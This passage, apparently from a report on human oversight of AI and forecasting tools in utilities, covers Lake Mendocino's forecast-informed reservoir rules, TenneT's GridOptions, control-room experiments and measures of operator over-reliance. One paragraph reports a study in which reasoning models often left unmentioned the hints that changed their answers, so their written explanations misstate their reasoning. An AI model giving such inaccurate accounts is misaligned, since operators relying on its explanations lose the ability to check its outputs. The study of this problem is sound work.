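Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, is a working example of many of these steps. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, now uses forecasts to decide how much water to hold back, an approach called forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO). The forecasts came mainly from physics-based weather models, with adjustments by human forecasters. The project is therefore a precedent for limiting how people use a forecast, but provides little evidence about AI.

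In winter, the old manual reserved all space above 68,400 acre-feet (about 84 million cubic metres) for floodwater. When storms pushed the lake above that level, the Corps had to release the extra water whatever the forecast. CBS News' *Sonoma County declares dry water supply for Russian River area* traces the push for change to 2013, when the rain stopped early but releases continued until May, leaving the lake half full.

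**Forecast skill.** The engineers first worked out how far ahead they needed to forecast. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) allows two days to release the extra water and one to three days for it to pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream, so the forecasts had to be good enough three to five days ahead.

In *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020) compared past forecasts with the water that reached the lake. The forecasts accounted for 84% of the variation in daily inflow one day ahead and 53% five days ahead. They accounted for 83% of the variation in total inflow over five days, because a storm that arrives a day late affects a five-day total less than a daily one. These figures overstate the accuracy of forecasts of large storms, because many of the days were dry. Forecasts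 of the largest inflows tended to be too low, by an estimated 9,700 acre-feet over five days in the worst case. Forecasts of no significant rain, which matter most for a decision to keep water, had a hit rate of 97%.

**Risk tolerance.** One proposed method for deciding how much water to release from a lake used 61 forecasts of inflow over the next 15 days. A computer calculated how full the lake would get under each forecast if nobody released any water. The forecast risk was the share of forecasts in which the lake exceeded 111,000 acre-feet, just below the emergency spillway. If 12 of the 61 exceeded it on a given day, the risk was about 20%. If the tolerance for that day was 10%, the operator would release enough water to reduce that number to six.

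To choose these tolerances, Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir*, simulated the years 1985 to 2010. They scored each candidate set of 15 daily tolerances as

score = (*S* + *Q*) × *N*

where *S* rewards water in the lake on 10 May, *Q* rewards less flooding downstream, and *N* is 0 if any water goes over the emergency spillway and 1 otherwise. *S* and *Q* each run from 0 to 1. The operators strongly wanted to avoid spills, so a single spill cancelled any amount of saved water.

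The researchers split the years in five ways, each time choosing the best set on 16 years and testing it on the other ten. Three splits produced the same set, which beat at least 92% of the other sets in each test. In another split, the 16 years did not include the flood of 1986, and the chosen set led to a spill when tested on that flood and scored zero. Choosing a tolerance from mild years is therefore as dangerous as training a model on them. Even the 1986 flood was smaller than one expected every 50 years, and the researchers present their final choice only as a proof of concept.

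The Corps adopted a simpler rule in the manual it approved in October 2025. Water managers may keep up to 11,650 acre-feet in the flood space, which raises the winter limit to 80,050 acre-feet. According to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, the draft plan based the extra storage on single five-day forecasts rather than the 61 versions, and left operators with full authority. The dam can release the extra water in about a day and a half at 4,000 cubic feet per second, the maximum rate for that lake level. This is within the two days that Talbot and Yeates allow. If a forecast proves wrong, 36,450 acre-feet of space remain below the spillway, compared with 48,100 under the old limit.

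An auditor can check the 11,650 acre-feet against a gauge. Within that band, the water manager decides how much to keep, so a dispute like the one over Wivenhoe could still arise, but only over a limited amount of water. The Corps also came to rely on forecasts in stages. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) describes computer trials, then temporary exceptions to the old manual from 2019, and then the permanent change. Jasperse and colleagues recommended enlarging the band only after forecasts improve, as judged by measures written into the manual.

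At the end of winter in 2020, the third driest year in 127, Lake Mendocino held over 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more water than it would have under the old rules. *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, published by Sonoma Water, the local water agency, says this water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021. This is plausible, since the lake fell to about 12,500 acre-feet that year, according to CBS News' *Lake Mendocino reservoir at capacity; will use new water release guidelines*. Sonoma Water also reports a 20% gain in the first year under the new manual. Both gains are measured against an estimate of what the lake would have held under the old rules, and both were reported by organisations that run the programme. There is some evidence that managers do not simply hoard water, because they used forecasts to empty flood space five times during the 2025 water year.

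Forecasts cannot make up for a lack of rain. In November 2026, Lake Mendocino was more than seven feet lower than a year earlier, and the Army Corps had closed both boat ramps (*Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops*, The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Jasperse and colleagues also found no significant difference in flood damage to buildings between the old rules and the forecast-based alternatives.

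The method may also work less well elsewhere. Atmospheric rivers, long streams of moist air that cross the Pacific, cause most of the floods at Lake Mendocino, and forecasters can see these storms coming days ahead. Talbot and Yeates report lower forecast skill in the central and south-eastern United States, where thunderstorms and tropical weather bring much of the heavy rain. If a dam there also needed five days' warning, its operators might have to use a smaller band, or none.

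## Presenting advice and training operators so that errors are caught

Limits on use keep a tool out of decisions it is unsuited to, but it will still make some errors within those limits. Whether operators catch these errors depends partly on how the screen presents the advice and what they have practised. The table compares five ways of presenting advice. The times are rough guesses for a grid operator handling one recommendation.

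| Design | How it could help | Evidence | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a range instead of one number | The operator sees when the tool is unsure | Good, but from volunteers using weather forecasts | Seconds |
| Ask for the operator's judgement first | The operator has an answer to compare with the tool's | People follow less wrong advice, but may also reject more right advice | Minutes |
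| Offer several options with evidence for and against | The operator has to compare plans, not just approve one | One control room uses it, without a test of its effect on errors | Minutes |
| Explain the output | The operator can look for a faulty input or step | Mixed | Seconds to minutes |
| Require a second source for severe actions | Information that the tool lacks can contradict it | Mostly accident reports and engineering judgement | Minutes |

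### Ranges and first judgements

In the northern line example, a forecast of 85% of the line's limit gives the operator no reason to look further, but a forecast of 75% to 108% does. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested this idea with volunteers who had to decide whether to pay for salting roads before a cold night. Volunteers who saw how uncertain the temperature forecast was made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions on its own, but volunteers who received both the advice and the uncertainty made the best decisions.

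A range covers only the errors that its designers allowed for. If the tool has the wrong position for a switch, it may show 80% to 90% when the true figure is 105%, and the narrow range makes the wrong answer look dependable. One remedy is to calculate the range separately. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chemical-plant tool with two models. One, trained by trial and error in a simulator, calculates an exact setting for a valve or cooler. The other, built from expert knowledge, calculates a range. If the exact setting falls outside the range, the screen shows only the range.

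Asking operators for a first judgement makes them form a view before the tool can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants decided first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's. Others had to ask for the AI's suggestion or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a utility that chooses a display by operators' preference may pick one that is less effective against over-reliance.

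Some of the reduction may come from people rejecting good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already recorded.

A utility can limit both the time spent and the number of correct recommendations rejected by asking operators for a first judgement only where errors are likely. Suppose each first judgement takes three minutes and the practice catches 35% of the errors that would otherwise get through. For 1,000 recommendations a year, 20 of them wrong, asking every time takes 50 hours and catches seven more errors. If 12 of the 20 errors occur among the 100 recommendations made in the most unusual conditions, asking only in those cases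 takes five hours and still catches about four.

### Several options: GridOptions

GridOptions, a tool used at the Dutch grid company TenneT, offers operators a choice of plans for relieving overloaded lines by changing the connections inside substations. A substation's lines meet at metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the bars. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two and reroutes the power, without TenneT having to pay any power station to change its output.

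Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version. It covers nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks have changed the flows. Its full method has six steps:

1. The evening before, the software takes the grid model and the forecasts of supply and demand for the next day.
2. A fast, approximate calculation estimates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations, first with all equipment working and then with individual pieces out of service.
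3. The software discards arrangements that would overload a line and favours those that stay safe for many hours in a row.
4. It joins the remaining arrangements into plans for the whole day and scores them on five aims: low flows with everything working, low flows after a failure, few switching times, few open couplers, and small changes from one arrangement to the next. Different weightings of these aims produce different best plans.
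5. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 that differ in the substations they use and in what they do well.
6. TenneT's usual simulator recalculates the flows for these plans more precisely, and a dashboard displays them side by side, with yellow and red marking the hours that exceed warning thresholds.

These steps use search and optimisation, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed them up. GridOptions is therefore AI in a broad sense, and its errors are more likely to come from bad data or approximations than from conditions missing from a training set. The developers report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

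Calculating new plans every day was impractical because it took too long and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan before they could use it. In the first deployment, TenneT instead gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans. The developers update it less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Only the last step runs every day. Operators can study each plan before they need it, but the shortlist may contain nothing suitable on an unusual day.

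*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators use the dashboard. They select the next day's data and look first at the default plan, in which every coupler is closed. They find the overloaded hours, then open a table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much. They add the alternative plans only after these steps, then pick the most promising one, check its flows in the same detail and open substation drawings to see which switches to move. This order resembles asking operators for a first judgement, because they diagnose the problem before they see any solutions.

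Nobody appears to have measured whether GridOptions reduces over-reliance. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue from its design that it mitigates both over-reliance and under-reliance, because it gives evidence for and against several options. All eight operators who used the tool took part in the user study. They completed 11 small tasks in the control room without failure, and their trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three of them, two chosen for their excellent results, also rated the tool's usability at 92 and their workload at zero. As Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the test included no situation in which the tool gave poor advice, so the scores show that operators could use the tool but not that they would catch its mistakes.

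Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches to move. This saves time when the plan is right, but the drawings may be their last chance to notice a wrong switching action, so the effect of skipping them would be worth testing.

Showing operators several options also gives little protection against an error that affects all of them. For example, if the grid model shows a line as available when a crew has taken it out of service, operators could compare the options carefully and still choose a bad plan.

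Developers can use operators' objections to improve the options the software proposes. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) presented operators with proposed grid arrangements and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into constraints for the software. Operators will waste less time rejecting impractical plans, although the constraints cover only the objections that were raised.

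### AI4REALNET

The European research project AI4REALNET, which develops AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic, could supply some of the missing tests. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios for the project. AI4REALNET also has software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures, and protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns planned to produce the results.

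Published results on whether operators catch bad advice from the project's assistants are hard to find. The closest is the GridOptions user study, which the project supported. High trust scores in the campaigns would not show whether operators catch bad advice either, since an operator can trust a tool highly and still check it.

### The control-room experiments in Turin

Abbas and colleagues, at Politecnico di Torino in Italy and Technological University Dublin, tested AI support in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They report on 47 chemical engineering students, although the group sizes they give, 23 and 25, add up to 48. Each student dealt with three situations lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed, and in the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. In the third, a temperature control failure set off a flood of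 alarms while the student had to keep the reactor from overheating.

Both groups of students had written procedures on the screen. One group also had a box that showed the likely cause of the problem, sometimes before any alarm, along with a shortened procedure and the exact setting to enter. The students with the box reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating guidelines more accurately and had fewer alarms. They also reported less workload. But the final consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

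The students with AI support also scored lower than those without it on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation, although the paper's abstract mentions increased awareness. Eye tracking showed that the students with AI support concentrated on the suggestion box and the control they had to adjust, and they opened fewer of the plant's other displays. The AI helped them less during the alarm flood, when they needed it most, because they found it hard to enter the changing settings precisely while handling everything else. Their accuracy fell and their workload rose.

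The experiment cannot show how many students would have followed bad advice, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as optimal throughout. One of their measures even counted any departure from them as an error. They inferred their warning about over-reliance from the lower awareness scores. Repeating the experiment with two or three wrong settings would test for over-reliance directly.

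Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, used the same simulated plant with 92 volunteers in four equal groups. The groups had different combinations of procedures (paper, on-screen or AI-based) and alarms (with or without colours for priority). The group with paper procedures and prioritised alarms rated its procedures more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. The difference is small and concerns opinions, not performance, but it is a reason to test a new display against well-organised paper as well as against a poor screen.

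### Why explanations can mislead

An explanation usually describes how a tool got from its data to its output, so it can describe the calculation accurately even when the data are wrong. Suppose the tool's explanation for its 85% forecast for the northern line is that the neighbouring line is carrying much of the power. A crew has taken that neighbouring line out of service, but anyone who has not read the shift log will find the explanation convincing. Checking it properly may take as long as working out the flow independently, so a busy operator may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the forecast is good.

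*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports experiments in which people and AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

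The 2025 re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, which linked feedback after each decision to better results, also suggests that explanations help when people get such feedback. Explanations tended to accompany results better than either the person or the AI achieved alone when feedback was given, and worse results when it was not. The studies compared also differed in other ways, but feedback could plausibly have this effect, because people need to see which explanations accompanied errors before they can tell a good one from a bad one. A utility could provide such feedback much sooner for forecasts than for maintenance.

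Explanations can also help if they make checking quicker. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. In a control room, the equivalent would be a short list of the most important assumptions and when each was last confirmed. For example, an operator who sees "Neighbouring line in service, last confirmed 06:10" listed under a forecast can check it against the shift log in a few seconds.

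Operators should be especially cautious with a language model's explanations, because the reason it gives may have had little to do with its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but operators should still check the underlying readings rather than trust an explanation because it sounds sensible.

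### A second source for severe actions

A simulation can be a limited second source. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that ranks possible actions and lets the operator test each one in a simulation before confirming it. The simulation can show that an action would overload another line, but not that its own database records a switch's position incorrectly.

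For severe actions, the utility can require a call to the substation or a reading from a meter that the tool does not use. If there are five such recommendations a month, five-minute checks would take 25 minutes in total. The rule also has to specify what happens when the sources disagree. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators received several calls that contradicted their silent alarms but did not act on the contradiction. A rule might suspend the tool's recommendation until someone resolves the difference, and have the operator use the fallback if the decision cannot wait that long.

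### Practice with a tool that fails

Letting operators experience a tool's errors during training seems to work better than only telling them that it can be wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a tool that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the tool's advice more thoroughly, though they still did not check everything they should have.

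The kind of failure operators experience in training also matters. In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell, 2016), 45 people trained for three and a half hours with a similar tool. For some the tool always worked, for some it gave wrong diagnoses, and for others it failed to report faults. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missing reports were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because they had learned that the tool could miss faults but was right when it gave a diagnosis. The differences in trust from training also disappeared during the test session, so one bad experience with a tool probably does not protect an operator for long.

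Drills should include both missing warnings and wrong recommendations. The errors should have a realistic cause, because random errors would only teach operators to be suspicious in general. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) offers a useful design. The AI is right in every scenario of the first phase but in only 60% of those in the second, where it fails under a specific condition that participants do not know about. A utility could do the same with a forecast that fails only when a cold spell falls on a holiday, and see how soon operators recognise the pattern.

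Drills make errors seem more common than they are. The operator described earlier, who sees 2,000 recommendations a year from a tool that errs once in 5,000 times, meets a real error about once every two and a half years. Four drills a year with three errors each would show that operator 12 errors a year, 30 times as many as in real use. Trainers should state the tool's real error rate and score wrongly rejected advice as well as wrongly accepted advice, or the operator may learn to reject too much advice.

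Operators also need to see their own results. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose that an AI assistant could show people patterns in their decisions, which they call mirroring. For example, an operator might learn that they caught five of six wrong forecasts but only one of six wrong switching plans, and then practise checking switching plans.

### Practice without the tool

Scheduled work without the tool maintains the skills operators need to question its advice and to do its job themselves. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, because continuous use of automatic systems could weaken their manual skills.

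A utility forecaster could prepare the demand forecast without the tool one day in ten, then compare it with the tool's forecast before anyone acts on either. This is safe and gives quick feedback. But mild days are little practice for extreme ones, so the utility also needs to replay past emergencies, such as Winter Storm Elliott, in a simulator. Maintenance planners could rank a sample of transformers from the raw readings before seeing the model's scores.

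How often operators need this practice is uncertain. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined studies of people who had stopped using a skill after training. After more than a year, the average person performed 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, that is worse than about 92% of newly trained people. Performance declined more on mental tasks and tasks that require accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that require speed, which is discouraging for control rooms. However, many of the studies involved people who had only just learned the skill, and experts may retain theirs for longer.

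A utility can use its own records to decide how often operators need to practise without the tool. For example, if a forecaster's error without the tool is 3% just after practice and rises by half a percentage point each month without practice, a utility that can tolerate 4% needs a session at least every two months. Without such records, a session every three months is a reasonable starting point, with one just before the season of highest risk. For 12 operators, four half-day sessions a year take about 200 working hours. The utility has to schedule and pay for those hours, because practice left for quiet periods is likely to be skipped when staff are short.

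### Extra steps in an emergency

Operators can fairly object that extra steps take time they do not have in an emergency. In the earlier example, an operator had 10 minutes to disconnect 1,500 MW. If the plan involves 12 circuits and the screen requires a 30-second confirmation for each, the confirmations alone take six minutes. Frequent prompts also lose their effect, because operators may dismiss them without reading them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of the warnings on their screens.

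Operators can do most of the checking before time is short. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to TenneT's operators think aloud as they worked. Time pressure rises as an event approaches, but uncertainty falls because the forecasts improve. The paper therefore proposes a different way of working for each stage. The day before, operators and the tool explore plans for several possible forecasts. During the day, they develop a set of plans to use in sequence as conditions change. After a sudden failure, the operator first looks at the existing plans, then limits the tool to searching one region for less than five minutes, and chooses a single plan.

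This moves the slow comparisons to hours when operators have time for them and leaves a short list of familiar plans for the emergency. Koster and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal with operators. It also works better for a forecast heatwave than for an unexpected combination of failures, for which nobody has prepared a plan.

Operators should keep at least one check in an emergency, because a tool is most likely to be wrong in extreme conditions. Checking the action that would do the most harm, for about a minute, uses a tenth of the 10 minutes. When disconnecting customers, for example, operators might independently confirm the largest circuit on the list, while an automatic block protects the hospitals. The utility can time crews in drills with and without the check. If the check regularly makes crews miss the deadline, they need to do it earlier, or engineers need to replace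 it with another automatic block.

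## Measuring reliance

To find out whether its limits, displays and drills work, a utility has to measure three things: how good the tool is, how well operators decide with it, and how well the operation runs without it. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on the others. Operators may follow every mistake an accurate tool makes, and a crew that catches those mistakes may still be unable to run the operation when the tool stops.

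| Measure | How to calculate it | What the utility needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Compare the tool's stated probabilities with how often the events happen | Outcomes for a large number of predictions |
| Error in extreme conditions | Average and worst miss on days beyond a limit fixed in advance | Records of rare days, or replays of them |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs | A reliable judgement of which outputs were wrong |
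| Under-reliance rate | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | The same judgement for right outputs |
| Time to detect tool failure | From the start of the failure until an operator recognises it | Unannounced drills |
| Time to recover | From that recognition to the first usable decision without the tool | Unannounced drills and a staffed fallback |

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures for operators' reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so at least five measured the first without the second. A utility that measured only over-reliance could score perfectly by teaching its operators to reject all of the tool's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, so their results are a poor guide to the rates to expect from trained operators.

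### How good the tool is

A tool is well calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. In this invented example, a utility groups its transformers by the chance of failure that the tool gave them at the start of the year:

| Stated chance of failure | Transformers | Failures expected | Failures that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 21 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 18 |
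| 50% | 40 | 20 | 9 |

The low probabilities are about right, but the tool overstates the high ones. If its stated probabilities were accurate, the last group would have nine or fewer failures less than one time in 1,000. A planner can read a stated 50% as nearer 20%. The comparison has to leave out transformers that crews replaced early.

Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If 0.5% of all transformers fail each year, a tool that gives every transformer a 0.5% chance of failing that year is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a planner choose which to visit. The utility therefore also needs the counts of missed failures and false alarms discussed earlier.

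For forecasts, the utility can check how often the true figure falls inside the stated range. Suppose a demand forecast gives a range that should contain actual demand on 90% of days. Over a year, it does so on 329 of 365 days, which is 90%, but on only six of the 12 most extreme days. If the range were equally reliable on all days, a result that bad would occur in fewer than one year in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the 12 days are independent. If they all fell in two cold spells, the errors within each spell probably had the same cause, and the evidence that the range is less reliable on extreme days is much weaker.

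The utility should decide what counts as extreme before it looks at the errors, for example the hottest and coldest 2% of days in the past 30 years. Otherwise a supplier can leave out a day when the tool did badly by calling it exceptional. The utility should report the largest error and its direction as well as the average. Because there are only a few such days each year, it will also need to test the current version of the tool on past storms, after training that version without data from them.

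### An example with 400 decisions

Suppose a utility tests its operators on 400 decisions in a simulator. The tool's output is right in 360 and wrong in 40.

| | Operators followed | Operators rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 342 | 18 | 360 |
| Tool wrong | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 364 | 36 | 400 |

Operators accepted 364 of the tool's 400 outputs, an agreement rate of 91%. They rejected 18 of the 360 right outputs, an under-reliance rate of 5%, and accepted 22 of the 40 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 55%. If rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right action, and rejecting a right output always leads to a wrong one, the operators end up right in 342 + 18 = 360 cases, or 90%. The tool alone would have achieved the same rate, because the operators introduced as many mistakes as they corrected.

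The assumption about rejections is generous, because an operator who realises that a switching plan is wrong still has to find a better one. If operators find the right action in only 12 of the 18 cases, they are right in 354 cases overall, or 88.5%, and do worse than the tool. The simulator record should therefore include what the operator did after rejecting an output.

With the same 91% agreement, operators could have been right in 81% to 99% of cases, depending on which outputs they rejected. Overall accuracy is a better measure but can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. Yet participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A company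 that looked only at the overall score might conclude that the explanations helped people catch errors.

The over-reliance rate is also much less certain than the under-reliance rate because it is based on 40 decisions rather than 360. Given sampling error, the true over-reliance rate could be from about 40% to 70%, while the true under-reliance rate is probably between 3% and 8%. If the utility changed its display and the over-reliance rate fell from 55% to 45% in another test of the same size, the drop could easily be due to chance.

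The utility should also separate commission errors, in which operators follow a bad recommendation, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. Suppose that 20 of the 40 wrong outputs were bad recommendations, of which operators followed seven, and the other 20 were missing warnings, where operators missed the problem 15 times. The error rate is 35% for commission and 75% for omission, a difference hidden by the combined rate of 55%. A new layout for recommendations would do little to reduce the omission errors, which are most of the total.

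### What the operator would have decided alone

When an operator follows a wrong output, the tool may have misled them, or they may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know what the operator thought before seeing the tool's answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. Their two measures use only the cases where the person's first answer and the tool's advice differ and one of them is right:

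relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the tool's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the tool right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own right answer ÷ times the person was right and the tool wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose that each of the 400 simulator decisions was a choice between two answers, such as whether a line will overload, and that operators gave a first answer each time:

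| First answer | Tool | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 306 | 306 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Relative AI reliance is 36/54, or 67%, and relative self-reliance is 18/24, or 75%. The totals match the earlier table. The 55% over-reliance rate counts 22 wrong outputs that operators followed, but they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only six of those cases. In the other 16, they had already reached the same wrong answer. Training operators to question the tool might help in the six cases, but in the 16 they need better information about the line or more practice at judging it.

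Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude those 16 cases, which is a drawback in a control room. An operator who glances at a quiet grid, expects no trouble, and then sees no warning has agreed with the tool, but may have missed evidence on the next screen. The utility therefore also needs the plain over-reliance rate.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose a demanding test of whether reliance is appropriate overall: the person and tool together must do better than either does alone. In the example, the operators' first answers were right in 330 cases (82.5%) and the tool's in 360. Together they were also right in 360, no better than the tool alone, so they fail the test. Like most laboratory scores, the test doesn't account for how serious each mistake is, so a utility might reasonably accept a failing result.

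In their own experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%, so participants were much better at keeping a right answer than at giving up a wrong one. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to about 39% but did not significantly change relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples made people better at accepting right advice but worse at resisting wrong advice, so reporting only one measure would have hidden either the benefit or the harm.

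A simpler measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of disagreements in which people switch to the tool's answer. In the example, operators switched in 42 of their 78 disagreements with the tool, or 54%. Like the agreement rate, this measure doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones, since it counts the 36 good switches and the six bad ones equally.

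Asking for a first answer can change how people respond to the advice, as it may have done with the veterinary radiologists, so it is best done only in the simulator. If operators don't give a first answer in their normal work, some test sessions should omit it too, to measure how much it changes the over-reliance rate.

### Live logs and questionnaires

Live logs are inexpensive and cover every shift, but they give only indirect signs of reliance. If the override rate falls from 9% to 5% over a year, either the tool has improved or operators have stopped checking it. A fall in forecasters' manual adjustments is ambiguous in the same way.

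The time an operator takes to accept a plan is no clearer a measure of reliance. An operator may accept a plan in three seconds after studying it that morning, or take four minutes because of a telephone call. A record of which evidence operators opened is somewhat better, because it can identify someone who never looked at the meter readings. However, Manzey and colleagues' experiments showed that such a record cannot identify someone who looked at the evidence but took nothing in.

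Logs are still useful for deciding which operators to test. If a shift's median time to accept a recommendation falls from 90 seconds to ten, or its operators stop overriding the tool, the utility has a reason to test that shift in the simulator. The utility can also check whether these signs indicate over-reliance by comparing each operator's log with their test results. Similarly, *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines how far the behaviour of 92 volunteers in a simulated control room predicts a correct response to alarms.

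Engineers could instead review past decisions to find which outputs were wrong. If the tool is wrong once in 100 times, though, a random sample of 200 accepted recommendations will contain only about two mistakes. The engineers can find more by starting with cases where later readings contradicted the tool, but this will miss errors that left no visible trace, such as an unnecessary switching action that did no harm.

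Questionnaires are even weaker evidence of reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did follow it more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what they did. People may also sincerely misjudge their own reliance. A questionnaire can help explain why an operator ignored a tool, but it can't measure how often the operator follows the tool when it is wrong.

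### Seeded-fault tests

A seeded-fault test solves the main problem with logs, because the people running it know which outputs are wrong. They take a recorded shift, plant an error with a realistic cause, such as a stuck meter or an out-of-date switch position, and have operators work through it in a simulator. Running the same shift without the error provides a comparison and shows how often operators reject correct outputs.

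Before the test, an engineer who will not take part should confirm that operators could catch each planted error with the information and time they will have. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the person's strategy. If an error contradicts nothing on the screens or in the shift log, marking operators down for missing it would penalise a sensible strategy. The engineer should also write down in advance what counts as catching the error, because examiners may otherwise be lenient with colleagues they believe would soon have noticed it.

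The number of errors to plant depends on the claim the utility wants to make. Suppose it wants to show that operators follow fewer than 5% of wrong outputs. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of catching *n* independent errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, where it is 4.8%. So if operators catch all 59, the utility can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. For any other rate *r*, the number needed is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *r*), rounded up. The table also gives the number of trials needed if operators follow one or two of the errors:

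| Rate to show they are below | None followed | One followed | Two followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The utility has to choose a column before the test starts. If it plans 59 trials, sees one failure and then adds 34 more, it gives itself a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

A test that allows no failures also fails many good operators. A crew that follows only 2% of wrong outputs has a 30% chance of getting through 59 trials without a mistake, so it will usually fail even though it easily meets the required rate. Allowing one failure in 93 trials is fairer, because a crew whose true rate is 1% would pass 76% of the time, compared with 55% in the 59-trial test.

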